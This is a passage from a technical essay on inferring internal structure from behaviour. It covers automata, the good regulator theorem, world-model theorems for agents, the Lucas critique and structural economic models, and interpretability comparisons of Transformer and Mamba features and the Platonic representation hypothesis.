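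That second machine needs many more states, because it has to count to 1,000. An experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states can rule it out. Moore proved that if two machines have at most *n* states each and their behaviour differs at all, some experiment of at most 2*n* − 1 steps reveals the difference. For machines with up to four states, this is seven steps, so an experimenter who can reset the machine can learn how it responds to any sequence of binary inputs by trying all 128 sequences of length seven.

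For 20 states, the same method takes 39 steps and about 550 billion sequences. Some of this work is unavoidable. Moore described machines that work like combination locks, where the output changes only after one particular sequence and any mistake sends the machine back to the start. A lock with 21 states can have any of 1,048,576 combinations of 20 binary inputs, and failed attempts give no hint about the right one. To work out a machine's structure from its behaviour, the experimenter must also already know a limit on its number of states, which is itself a structural fact that no experiment of this kind can supply.

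#### Linear systems

The internal state of a linear system is a list of numbers, and both the next state and the output are weighted sums of the current state and the input. In the early 1960s, Rudolf Kalman showed that the behaviour of such a system determines its smallest internal description up to a change of coordinates. Behaviour doesn't reveal parts that the input can't influence or that never affect the output.

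A change of coordinates can considerably alter the description of a system's internal structure. Suppose a box has two internal variables, *x* and *y*. At each step, *x* is halved, *y* is divided by five, and the input is then added to both. The output is *x* + *y*. A single input of 1 produces the outputs 2, 0.7, 0.29 and so on.

We can also describe the box by *y* and the total, *z* = *x* + *y*. The next total is 0.5*z* − 0.3*y* plus twice the input, and the output is *z*. This gives the same sequence, 2, 0.7, 0.29. But here *y* affects *z*, while in the first description *x* and *y* are independent. An engineer could build a circuit of either kind. From the outside, we can tell that the box has at least two variables and that their effects fade by the factors 0.5 and 0.2, but not whether its parts interact.

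### The good regulator theorem

Ashby, whose 1956 textbook gave the black box its standard form, later claimed that successful control reveals something about what is inside the controller. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) announced a theorem that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning it has the same structure. Conant and Ashby inferred that making a model is necessary. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

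The proof concerns a regulator that wants an outcome to be as predictable as possible. Take a heating system that responds to the weather:

1. Suppose that on cold days it sometimes chooses a setting that makes the room 20 degrees and sometimes one that makes it 18. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces the same temperature whenever the weather is the same.
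2. If two settings both give 20 degrees on cold days, switching between them at random achieves nothing. Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity.
3. Without it, the weather alone determines the setting.

The theorem establishes only this last point. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objects that this is a very weak notion of a model, since a device that copies the system's state to its output would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes that state directly, so the regulator never has to reconstruct it. Another forum post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main result "correct but trivial".

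Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives only evidence about the system, such as a barometer reading. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state given the evidence and used only those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on this version and allows the outcome to be partly random. But a regulator could act as if it had calculated these probabilities without calculating any, so its behaviour still doesn't establish how it works internally.

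The second stage adds a delay and a penalty for storing more information. Suppose a forecaster reads the barometer in the morning, writes a note, and throws the reading away. In the afternoon, someone offers a bet on rain, and the forecaster has only the note to go by. If the bet is always at even odds, the note needs to record only whether rain is more likely than not. But if any odds are possible, a note that recorded 60% and 70% chances the same way would sometimes lead to a bad decision, such as when the bet is worth taking only if the chance is above 65%. The note must therefore distinguish every probability. If it is also as short as possible, it can't distinguish between readings that imply the same probability, so it amounts to a record of the chance of rain in some code.

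Wentworth's theorem gives four conditions under which a regulator of any system must store a model of it, meaning the probabilities of the system's states: the regulator makes optimal decisions, it receives information in at least two instalments, it stores as little as possible, and the later information can pose enough different problems to distinguish any two sets of probabilities. The reasoning resembles Myhill and Nerode's, with pieces of evidence in place of strings and later problems in place of continuations.

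This repair gives a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure, but two of its conditions are already assumptions about that structure. They are that the regulator has a store and that the store holds no more than the regulator needs. The second condition is needed because a forecaster who keeps every barometer reading can bet just as well without writing down a probability.

### A world model from an agent's choices

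Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that needs no assumption about storage. They define a world model as a set of estimates, within some margin of error, of how likely each next state is after each action in each state. They ask whether an agent that can achieve many goals must have one, and their answer depends on what the agent does, not on how it works. The theorem assumes the following:

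- The environment has finitely many states, and every state can be reached from every other. There are at least two actions. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.
- The agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
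- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 10%, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often.

#### The extraction procedure

In this procedure, we offer the agent a choice between two bets and record which one it takes. Suppose a warehouse robot's attempts to pick up a parcel succeed with probability 70%, and we want to infer this probability from its choices.

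1. Give the robot a goal with two options. In the first, it must turn left now and then succeed in at most *k* of 100 attempts to pick up the parcel. In the second, it must turn right now and then succeed in more than *k* of 100.
2. Look only at the first move, which commits the robot to one option. It doesn't have to make the 100 attempts.
3. Repeat the question with larger and larger values of *k*. When *k* is small, the second option is easier, and when *k* is large, the first is easier.
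4. Record the value at which the robot switches from right to left. For an optimal robot this is 70, the median number of successes.
5. Subtract one half and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 69.5%.

Applying this to every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that satisfies the assumptions, and its only input is the agent's policy, the rule that selects an action for each goal and history.

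An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by an arbitrary amount. Richens and colleagues proved that if the true probability is *p*, the error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

One hundred attempts correspond to a depth of 201, since each attempt involves two sub-goals and the first turn is another. For *p* = 70%, the largest possible errors in percentage points are:

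| Depth of goals | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 15.3 | 45.8 |
| 201 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| 2,001 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

An agent that usually fails still reveals the probabilities accurately if its limited competence extends to deep enough goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove this for agents that are optimal at goals one step ahead. Any choices such an agent makes would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and the probabilities of those effects could be anything. An observer therefore can't infer anything about these probabilities from the agent's behaviour.

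#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each length. For goals up to depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for agents with the least training to 0.031 for those with the most.

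All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still worked well on average, which suggests that it can work on less competent agents than the proof covers. But for the best-trained agents, increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had failed to learn.

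Richens and colleagues built the agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The results show that the procedure can recover this model without having access to it. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's most interesting implication, which is that agents built without an explicit world model still acquire one.

### Extensions and objections from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent acts predictably and sees the state. Randomness weakens the guarantee, and δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss every time and reveal nothing.

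Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. Suppose a transition has a 30% chance of success. An optimal agent prefers a bet on three failures in a row (0.7³ ≈ 34%) to a bet on one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.7⁴ ≈ 24%). These two choices imply that the probability is between 27.6% and 31.8%. With enough such comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√*n*.

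When extended to hidden states, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after the first move, an agent can achieve these goals as well as possible by moving at random, because nothing penalizes it for taking a long time. The only skill it needs is knowing which bet is better. A time limit might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true states, an agent that sees nothing useful wouldn't need to know anything about the underlying world.

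This weakens the suggestion that the theorem explains skilful behaviour. The goals in the proof test whether the agent knows the odds, and an agent that passes might still be unable to find its way around a warehouse efficiently.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the competence condition. They prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the goal and the current state, and the agent is less than optimal, it violates every fixed limit on δ once goals are deep enough, because small defects compound. For example, if an agent achieves each sub-goal 99% as often as an optimal agent, it achieves 300 in a row only about 5% as often.

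They therefore examine one transition at a time. For a depth of 100, they calculate that the error for a transition that passes their test is at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. But whoever runs the test must already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the test is useful for auditing an agent's knowledge, not for discovering facts about its environment.

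Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a maze of 625 cells, at transitions that had passed. The agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model learned from experience.

Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent is wrong about the world or bad at planning.

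#### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The warehouse robot could run on a table that lists the correct move for every goal and history. For the parcel questions with *k* from 0 to 100, the table would contain 70 entries for "right" followed by 31 for "left". The procedure would recover 69.5% from these entries, although no part of the robot would predict what will happen to a parcel.

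The 70 entries of one kind followed by 31 of another can fairly be called a record of the probability in a clumsy notation, and that is all the theorem implies. But the way the robot stores the probability matters to an engineer who wants to correct it after someone fits a better gripper. If the robot stores an estimate, the engineer changes one number, but if it uses the table, they have to find and rewrite every entry that depends on the probability.

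Nobody could build such a table for deep goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a practical agent has to compress what it knows. Wentworth's forecaster shows how limited storage can force an agent to keep probabilities. This makes an internal model more plausible, but the argument now relies on the agent's limited memory as well as its behaviour.

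*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many artificial-life systems perform tasks with apparently no model inside. Its theorem concerns how an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task, so the model may be part of the observer's description rather than a component of the agent.

Interpretability researchers can look for a component directly. Richens and colleagues point out that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must also encode a world model, since they determine its policy. To test whether the agent uses that model, researchers change the part of the activations that seems to represent some fact and check whether the agent acts as if the fact had changed. Looking inside can also reveal knowledge that the black-box procedure misses, because an agent may have learned its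 environment accurately but plan so badly that its choices reveal little of that knowledge.

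## The record of economic models under changed policy

Wentworth's gearbox example suggests that knowing how a system works inside helps most when conditions change. Economists have a practical reason to test this, because governments want to know what a new policy will do before adopting it. One approach is to fit a relation between past policies and outcomes, which treats the economy as a black box. The other is to build a structural model of what households and firms want, can afford and expect, and use it to calculate how they would respond to the new policy.

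The Phillips curve is the best-known fitted relation. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published almost a century of British data in which wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. By the early 1970s, most major forecasting models implied that a government could lower unemployment permanently by accepting more inflation.

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that models fitted to past data could not establish the effects of a new policy, however well they forecast under the old one. His argument is now called the Lucas critique. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect, and what they expect depends on policy, so a relation fitted to their decisions under one policy will generally change under another.

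### A Phillips curve that breaks

Lucas imagines sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level. Producing more is worthwhile if the price has risen because demand has shifted towards their product, but not if all prices have risen together. Sellers can't tell these cases apart, so they partly mistake unexpected inflation for higher demand and produce more. Inflation they expected doesn't lead them to produce more.

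A simplified version with invented numbers expresses this as unemployment:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

1. For twenty years, inflation varies between 0% and 4% around an average of 2%, and people expect 2%.
2. An economist finds that unemployment is 7% when inflation is 0%, 6% when it is 2%, and 5% when it is 4%. The line "7 − 0.5 × inflation" fits perfectly.
3. According to this line, inflation of 8% would reduce unemployment to 3%. The government adopts 8% as its permanent policy.
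4. Once people expect 8%, inflation no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to 6%. The line that fits the new data is "10 − 0.5 × inflation".

More data from the first twenty years would not have revealed the problem, because the line was exactly right for that period.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, it depends on how much of an unexpected price rise sellers attribute to their own market. If prices in individual markets have a variance of 4 around the general price level, and the general level has a variance of 1 around its expected value, sellers attribute 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the rise to their own market. If a more erratic policy raises the variance of the general level to 16, the share falls to 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. An unexpected price rise of the same size then has a quarter of its former effect, so the slope in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

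### Temporary and permanent tax credits

Expectations can greatly change a policy's effect. Lucas gives the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated the effects of such credits as if firms regarded every change as permanent, although governments often use the credits temporarily to stimulate investment.

Suppose a machine costs 100, the cost of capital is 14% a year, and the machine loses 15% of its value each year. Owning it for a year costs 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of new and used machines alike, so the annual cost falls by 10%, to 26.1.

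Now suppose the credit is usually off for five years and then on for one. A firm that buys during the credit year pays 90, or 102.6 with the cost of capital. A year later the credit has ended and the machine is worth 85, so owning it for the year has cost 17.6. In a year without the credit, the cost is 30.7, because there is a one-in-five chance that a credit will arrive next year and reduce the machine's resale value. The temporary credit therefore lowers the annual cost by 13.1 instead of 2.9, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms adjusted more slowly than he assumed.

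Lucas did not object to using fitted models for short-term forecasts. Forecasters regularly adjusted their equations in response to recent errors, and this worked well while expectations changed slowly. He argued that even structural models can predict only the effects of a rule that people know and understand. They cannot predict the effects of an arbitrary series of unannounced decisions, because nobody can say what people would expect.

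### The historical evidence

In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years. *Gears vs Behavior* treats this as the standard example of how a model without gears can fail, and notes that Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted this failure from simple models of individual decisions.

Longer records also contain shifts of this kind. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied annual data for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found that the wage equations changed greatly when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s.

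The next major policy change, in October 1979, produced a less clear result. The US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it conducted monetary policy in order to reduce inflation. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found little evidence that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

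#### Testing the structural models

Lucas's critique encouraged economists to build models in which people optimize and look ahead. In *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) tested whether such models were more stable than the kind they were meant to replace. The 1999 version, *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, compares small models of the US economy using quarterly data from 1966 to 1997.

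The backward-looking model predicts inflation and output from their own past values and a few other variables. In the two forward-looking models, which come from theories of optimizing households and firms, inflation and output depend on what people expect them to be next quarter. One of these models treats shocks to the economy as unrelated from quarter to quarter, and the other allows them to persist.

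Estrella and Fuhrer estimated each model separately for the periods before and after the 1979 change, then tested whether one set of parameters could describe both. A small p-value means the observed difference would be unlikely if the parameters had stayed the same. They also estimated the models on data up to September 1979 and compared the models' quarter-by-quarter inflation predictions with actual inflation.

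| Model | p-value for a break in 1979 | Correlation of predicted and actual inflation, 1966–1979 | Same correlation, 1979–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Forward-looking, unrelated shocks | 0.000000000000009 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The backward-looking model passed, and both forward-looking models failed. One would expect the opposite if structural models were automatically more durable than fitted relations.

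But the backward-looking model's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most damaging break date instead of choosing one in advance, they rejected this model's stability too (p = 0.019), though much less strongly than that of the others. When they also required the Federal Reserve's behaviour to stay the same, no model was stable. An approximate correction for the limited data raised the last p-value in the table from 0.0015 to 0.11.

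The simplest forward-looking model failed only because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. It fitted the data so badly that its other parameters were too uncertain to test. A poor model can therefore appear stable because its estimates are imprecise.

#### Why a structural model can fail

Estrella and Fuhrer give two reasons why a model of optimizing people might fail after a policy change. The model may misdescribe what people want or what constrains them, or it may misdescribe how they form expectations. A fitted relation can still hold if the policy change is modest or if people base their expectations on the past.

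In the invented Phillips curve example, suppose a structural economist mistakenly assumes that people believe the new 8% policy at once, when people actually close half the gap between their expectation and 8% each year.

| Year of new policy | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Fitted line's prediction | Structural prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 5% | 4.5% | 3% | 6% |
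| 3 | 6.5% | 5.25% | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | 7.25% | 5.6% | 3% | 6% |

In the first year, the fitted line is exactly right and the structural model is wrong by 3 percentage points. By the fourth year, the structural model is much closer. An economist who tests the models over one year will therefore reach a different conclusion from one who tests them over ten. A structural model stays accurate under a new policy only to the extent that the structure it assumes is correct.

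There have been few chances to run such tests. Estrella and Fuhrer considered three possible changes in US policy over 32 years and found statistical evidence for only one, in 1979. A test can detect that a relation shifted, but it can't easily separate the effect of the policy from the effects of other changes in the same period, such as those in oil prices and the long-term growth of output. If a test finds no shift, that may be only because the policy changes were small. As Estrella and Fuhrer point out, a model that has survived past changes may still fail under a new kind of change.

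### Predicting the results of an experiment

Randomized experiments reduce the problem of simultaneous changes. In 1997, Mexico introduced PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. The payments, including some not tied to schooling, averaged about a quarter of family income.

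Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used the experiment to test a structural model. They estimated the model without data from families who had received the subsidy, used it to predict the subsidy's effects, and compared the predictions with the measured effects. The 2003 version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, describes the method and results in detail.

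In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and how each child aged 6 to 15 will spend their time. Children can go to school or stay at home, and those aged 12 or over can also work for pay. The couple values having children, the children's schooling and the family's consumption, and considers how today's choices affect later years.

Nobody had yet received the subsidy, so a purely statistical model could not have predicted its effect from these data. The structural model could predict it from the variation in children's wages. If a child can earn 100 pesos, the family gives up 100 pesos by sending them to school. A subsidy of 40 pesos reduces that loss to 60, so the behaviour of families whose children could earn only 60 pesos helps predict the subsidy's effect. This inference depends on parents treating money from a subsidy like money from wages.

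For children aged 12 to 15 in the programme villages, predicted attendance was within 1 percentage point of actual attendance, which was about 75% for girls and 77% for boys. Most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy, so predicting their attendance is easier than predicting the change that the subsidy caused. For girls, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, and three ways of calculating the measured effect gave increases between 7.9 and 10.3 points.

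The model did worse for boys. It predicted an effect about as large as for girls, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model also tended to underestimate this age group's attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so the close match in overall attendance may be partly due to errors that cancelled out. Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families. In the full sample, the measured effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls.

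The model's largest errors were for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the groups were small and the measured effects were imprecise.

Todd and Wolpin also mention two earlier studies that compared structural and statistical models. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used data from before 1982 to forecast how workers at one firm would respond to a bonus for retiring, and the structural model did better. Keane and Wolpin forecast the later careers of young men, and their structural model predicted white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

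#### Policies that the experiment didn't include

The experiment tested only one schedule of payments, but researchers can use a structural model to estimate the effects of others. Nearly all children in grades three to five already attended school, so Todd and Wolpin calculated what would happen if the government stopped paying for those grades and raised the payments for grades six to nine by about 45%. At roughly the same cost, the share of girls finishing ninth grade would rise by 3.4 percentage points compared with the original programme, and the share of boys by 3.8. Slightly fewer children would finish sixth grade.

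Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago reached a similar conclusion with a different model, which treats each child's schooling as a separate decision and doesn't let families choose how many children to have. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, a survey of the field, Todd and Wolpin (2023) find the agreement perhaps surprising, given how much the models differ. By Levins's test for robust theorems, the agreement adds some confidence in the result.

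The survey also explains why it helps to withhold some data. Researchers often revise a model until it fits, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. Withholding the data from treated villages avoids this problem, provided the researchers don't look at it while revising. But it also makes some effects impossible to estimate. For instance, if families feel ashamed of accepting public money, researchers can't estimate how much that matters using only data from villages without the programme.

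### Finding out only what the question requires

Economists can sometimes compromise between a complete structural model and a fitted relation. James Heckman drew one such compromise from a 1953 essay by Jacob Marschak and called it Marschak's maxim. For many policy questions, an economist needs to know only the combinations of a structural model's parameters that determine the answer. These are often easier to estimate than the separate parameters.

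Todd and Wolpin give an example of predicting a new policy's effect without estimating how people weigh money against time at home. Suppose a government plans to pay 60 a week to single mothers who don't have a job. A woman with 100 in other income and a possible wage of 300 would have 160 if she stayed at home and 400 if she worked. Without the programme, a woman with 160 in other income and a possible wage of 240 faces the same choice. The economist can predict the first woman's behaviour from that of women in the second position.

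The method still assumes that women in the two positions have similar preferences on average and that they care only about the amount of money, not where it comes from. If some women would refuse the payment out of shame, the prediction is wrong. But the method works for every structural model that meets these conditions, so the economist doesn't have to know which one is correct.

#### Sufficient statistics

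Raj Chetty's *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* (2009) applies the same idea to assessing whether a policy makes people better or worse off. For certain questions, many different structural models lead to the same formula, which contains only a few quantities that economists can measure. These quantities resemble Levins's sufficient parameters.

Suppose the tax on a drink rises from 1.00 to 1.10 per bottle and sales fall by 1,000 bottles. Buyers valued each of those bottles at between 1.00 and 1.10 more than it cost to make, because they bought it at the old tax but not at the new one. The lost value is therefore about 1,000 × 1.05 = 1,050. The estimate is the same whether a few people gave up the drink or many people bought slightly less.

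The calculation assumes that buyers choose in their own interest, that production costs per bottle stay the same, that the drink doesn't harm anyone else, and that no other market is distorted. It also uses buyers' response to a small change from the current tax. Evaluating a tax of 5.00 requires knowing how buyers would respond at much higher prices, which takes either new data or more assumptions about structure.

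#### Responses to policy shocks

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) found a way to evaluate a new rule for monetary policy without committing to one model of the economy. They start from measurements of how the economy responds to policy shocks, which are changes in interest rates or expected future rates that the current rule and the state of the economy don't explain.

Suppose an oil shock would raise inflation by 1 point this year and 1.5 points next year under the current rule. Economists have also measured the effects of two kinds of news, both announced today:

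- A rate 1 point higher this year reduces inflation by 0.5 points in both years.
- A rate 1 point higher next year reduces inflation by 0.25 points this year and 0.5 points next year.

One unit of the first kind of news and two units of the second reduce inflation by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point this year and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points next year, which exactly cancels the oil shock. A rule that kept inflation on target would therefore have made rates 1 point higher this year and 2 points higher next year. If economists have also measured how each kind of news affects unemployment, they can combine those effects in the same proportions.

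*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) explains that the method requires policy to affect private behaviour only through the expected future path of the policy instrument, here the interest rate. People who expect the same path must behave the same way whether it results from a new rule or from a series of shocks under the old one. The economy must also be linear, so that doubling a shock doubles its effects and the effects of separate shocks add up.

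Many structural models meet these conditions, and the measured responses already include any changes in expectations about future rates. The method therefore avoids the Lucas critique within this class without anyone having to decide which model is right. Lucas's own model of sellers falls outside the class because a more erratic policy changes how sellers interpret every price they see, even if they expect the same path of interest rates.

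The example requires measurements of how people respond to news about rates in each future year. But economists have reliable evidence on only a few kinds of policy shock, so they can often only approximate the effects of a new rule.

How the policy change reaches the public also matters. McKay and Wolf's calculation assumes that people learn the whole path at the start, while other methods create the path through a new surprise in each period. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) acknowledges that if the surprises kept departing from their usual pattern, forward-looking people would notice and revise their beliefs about future policy, and the responses measured in the past would no longer apply. The usual defence, which goes back to Leeper and Zha, is that people would take a long time to notice a sufficiently small intervention. By that argument, these surprise-based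 methods are most reliable for policies that differ least from those already tried.

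## Experiments on neural networks

Researchers can read every number in a neural network and run it as often as they like, whereas economists can seldom look inside a household or rerun a year under a different policy. Neural network researchers can therefore test the claims from the 2022 exchange on the kind of system it was about. If the slogan is right, methods that read a network's inside should fail on a new architecture. If John is right, researchers should be able to find such methods that work across architectures.

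Most of these methods start from activations, the values of a network's internal units. A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with something recognizable in the input, such as a closing bracket or a mention of the law. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. This is a small extra network that learns, without being given the features in advance, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Its training penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and having many items active at once.

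### Transformers and Mamba

Most language models are Transformers, in which each word can draw directly on any earlier word. Mamba, an architecture from 2023, instead compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each new word. Switching from a Transformer to Mamba is a milder change than the one Rumbelow worried about, since gradient descent trains both kinds of model to predict the next word.

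In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of both models to turn its 768 activations into 24,576 features. They ran both models on a million tokens (words or parts of words) and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. A correlation of 1 means two features rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

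The average best correlation was 0.74. This number is hard to interpret alone, because the best of several hundred thousand candidates may look good by luck, and because training an autoencoder is itself partly random. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with less and less difference between the two sides:

| Where the search for matching features took place | Average best correlation |
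|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Switching to Mamba lowered the average similarity between matched features by only 0.02 compared with retraining the same architecture. Most of the gap between the average and a perfect score of 1 appears even when the network stays the same, so it comes from the autoencoders. When Wang and colleagues matched individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

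The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single punctuation mark or suffix. Features with a more complex theme typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two models were also trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, so the experiment can't separate what all language models have in common from what these two learned from that text. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that autoencoders recover only some of a network's features, and the ones they miss may differ more between the models.

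Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that Transformers and Mamba use to continue a repeated phrase. If "Rosa" appears again after "Rosa Klein", a language model tends to predict "Klein". In Transformers, one component marks each word with the word before it, and a later component uses these marks to find the word that followed the earlier "Rosa". To find out how Mamba does this, they replaced activations at chosen points with ones from an altered text and measured how much the prediction changed. Layer 17 of 24 mattered most. In that layer, a step that mixes neighbouring words stores the pair in Mamba's running state, and Mamba retrieves it at the second "Rosa".

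Wang and colleagues conclude that both architectures use the same algorithm, except that Mamba stores the pair one position late, at the word after "Klein". They don't know why. They compared the circuits by inspection and had no score for their similarity.

These results are evidence against the prediction that methods that read a system's internals fail on new architectures. Researchers had developed sparse autoencoders mainly on Transformers, and the method also worked on Mamba and on RWKV, a third architecture. It could work without all internal structure carrying over, because an autoencoder needs only a list of activations. The neuron comparison failed because Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the neurons that people compare across Transformers. The findings carried over less completely than the method did. Many features had close counterparts across architectures, while the circuit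 matched in outline but differed in a detail that nobody had predicted.

A more recent comparison reports much stronger agreement, but its evidence is much weaker. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found that 99.98% of a Mamba model's features "align" with features of a small Pythia model. They recorded only whether each feature was active on each of 10 million tokens. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was.

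The best match for any Mamba feature scored 0.41, and the threshold for alignment was 0.35. Two features that are active equally often reach 0.35 if they share just over half of their tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores and concede that they had no chance baseline. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38 by chance. Features are usually active much less often than that, but without a baseline the 99.98% can't support a conclusion in either direction.

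### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the strongest claim about shared internal structure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They argued that the same world produces both images and sentences, so a good enough model of either should represent that world in the same way. If they are right, a researcher who studied the inside of one capable network would learn something about all of them.

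A network represents an input as a list of numbers, and two networks may use lists of different lengths. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network places close together:

1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For one image, find the 10 other images that a vision model places nearest to it.
3. For its caption, find the 10 other captions that a language model places nearest.
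4. Count how many of the 10 belong to the same image–caption pairs. If two do, the score is 0.2.
5. Average over all 1,024 pairs.

Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, since 10 is roughly 1% of 1,023. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that did well on many tasks resembled each other, while the weak ones varied.

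The method uses the internals of both networks and applies to any network that turns inputs into lists of numbers. John said this kind of method should exist. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether the finding is as general as the method.

#### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the scores by chance. Researchers also usually report only the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. With 24 layers in one model and 32 in the other, the reported score is the highest of 768.

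The correction is to shuffle the captions many times, so that they no longer match the images, and recalculate the score each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. The cutoff for the highest 5% of the shuffled scores becomes the new zero. If the cutoff is 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For measures that compare the whole arrangement of the inputs, the link with language ability weakened greatly. The correlation for one such measure fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As language ability increased, the models became more similar in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks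 converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them does not establish exactly what the models share.

#### Larger collections of images

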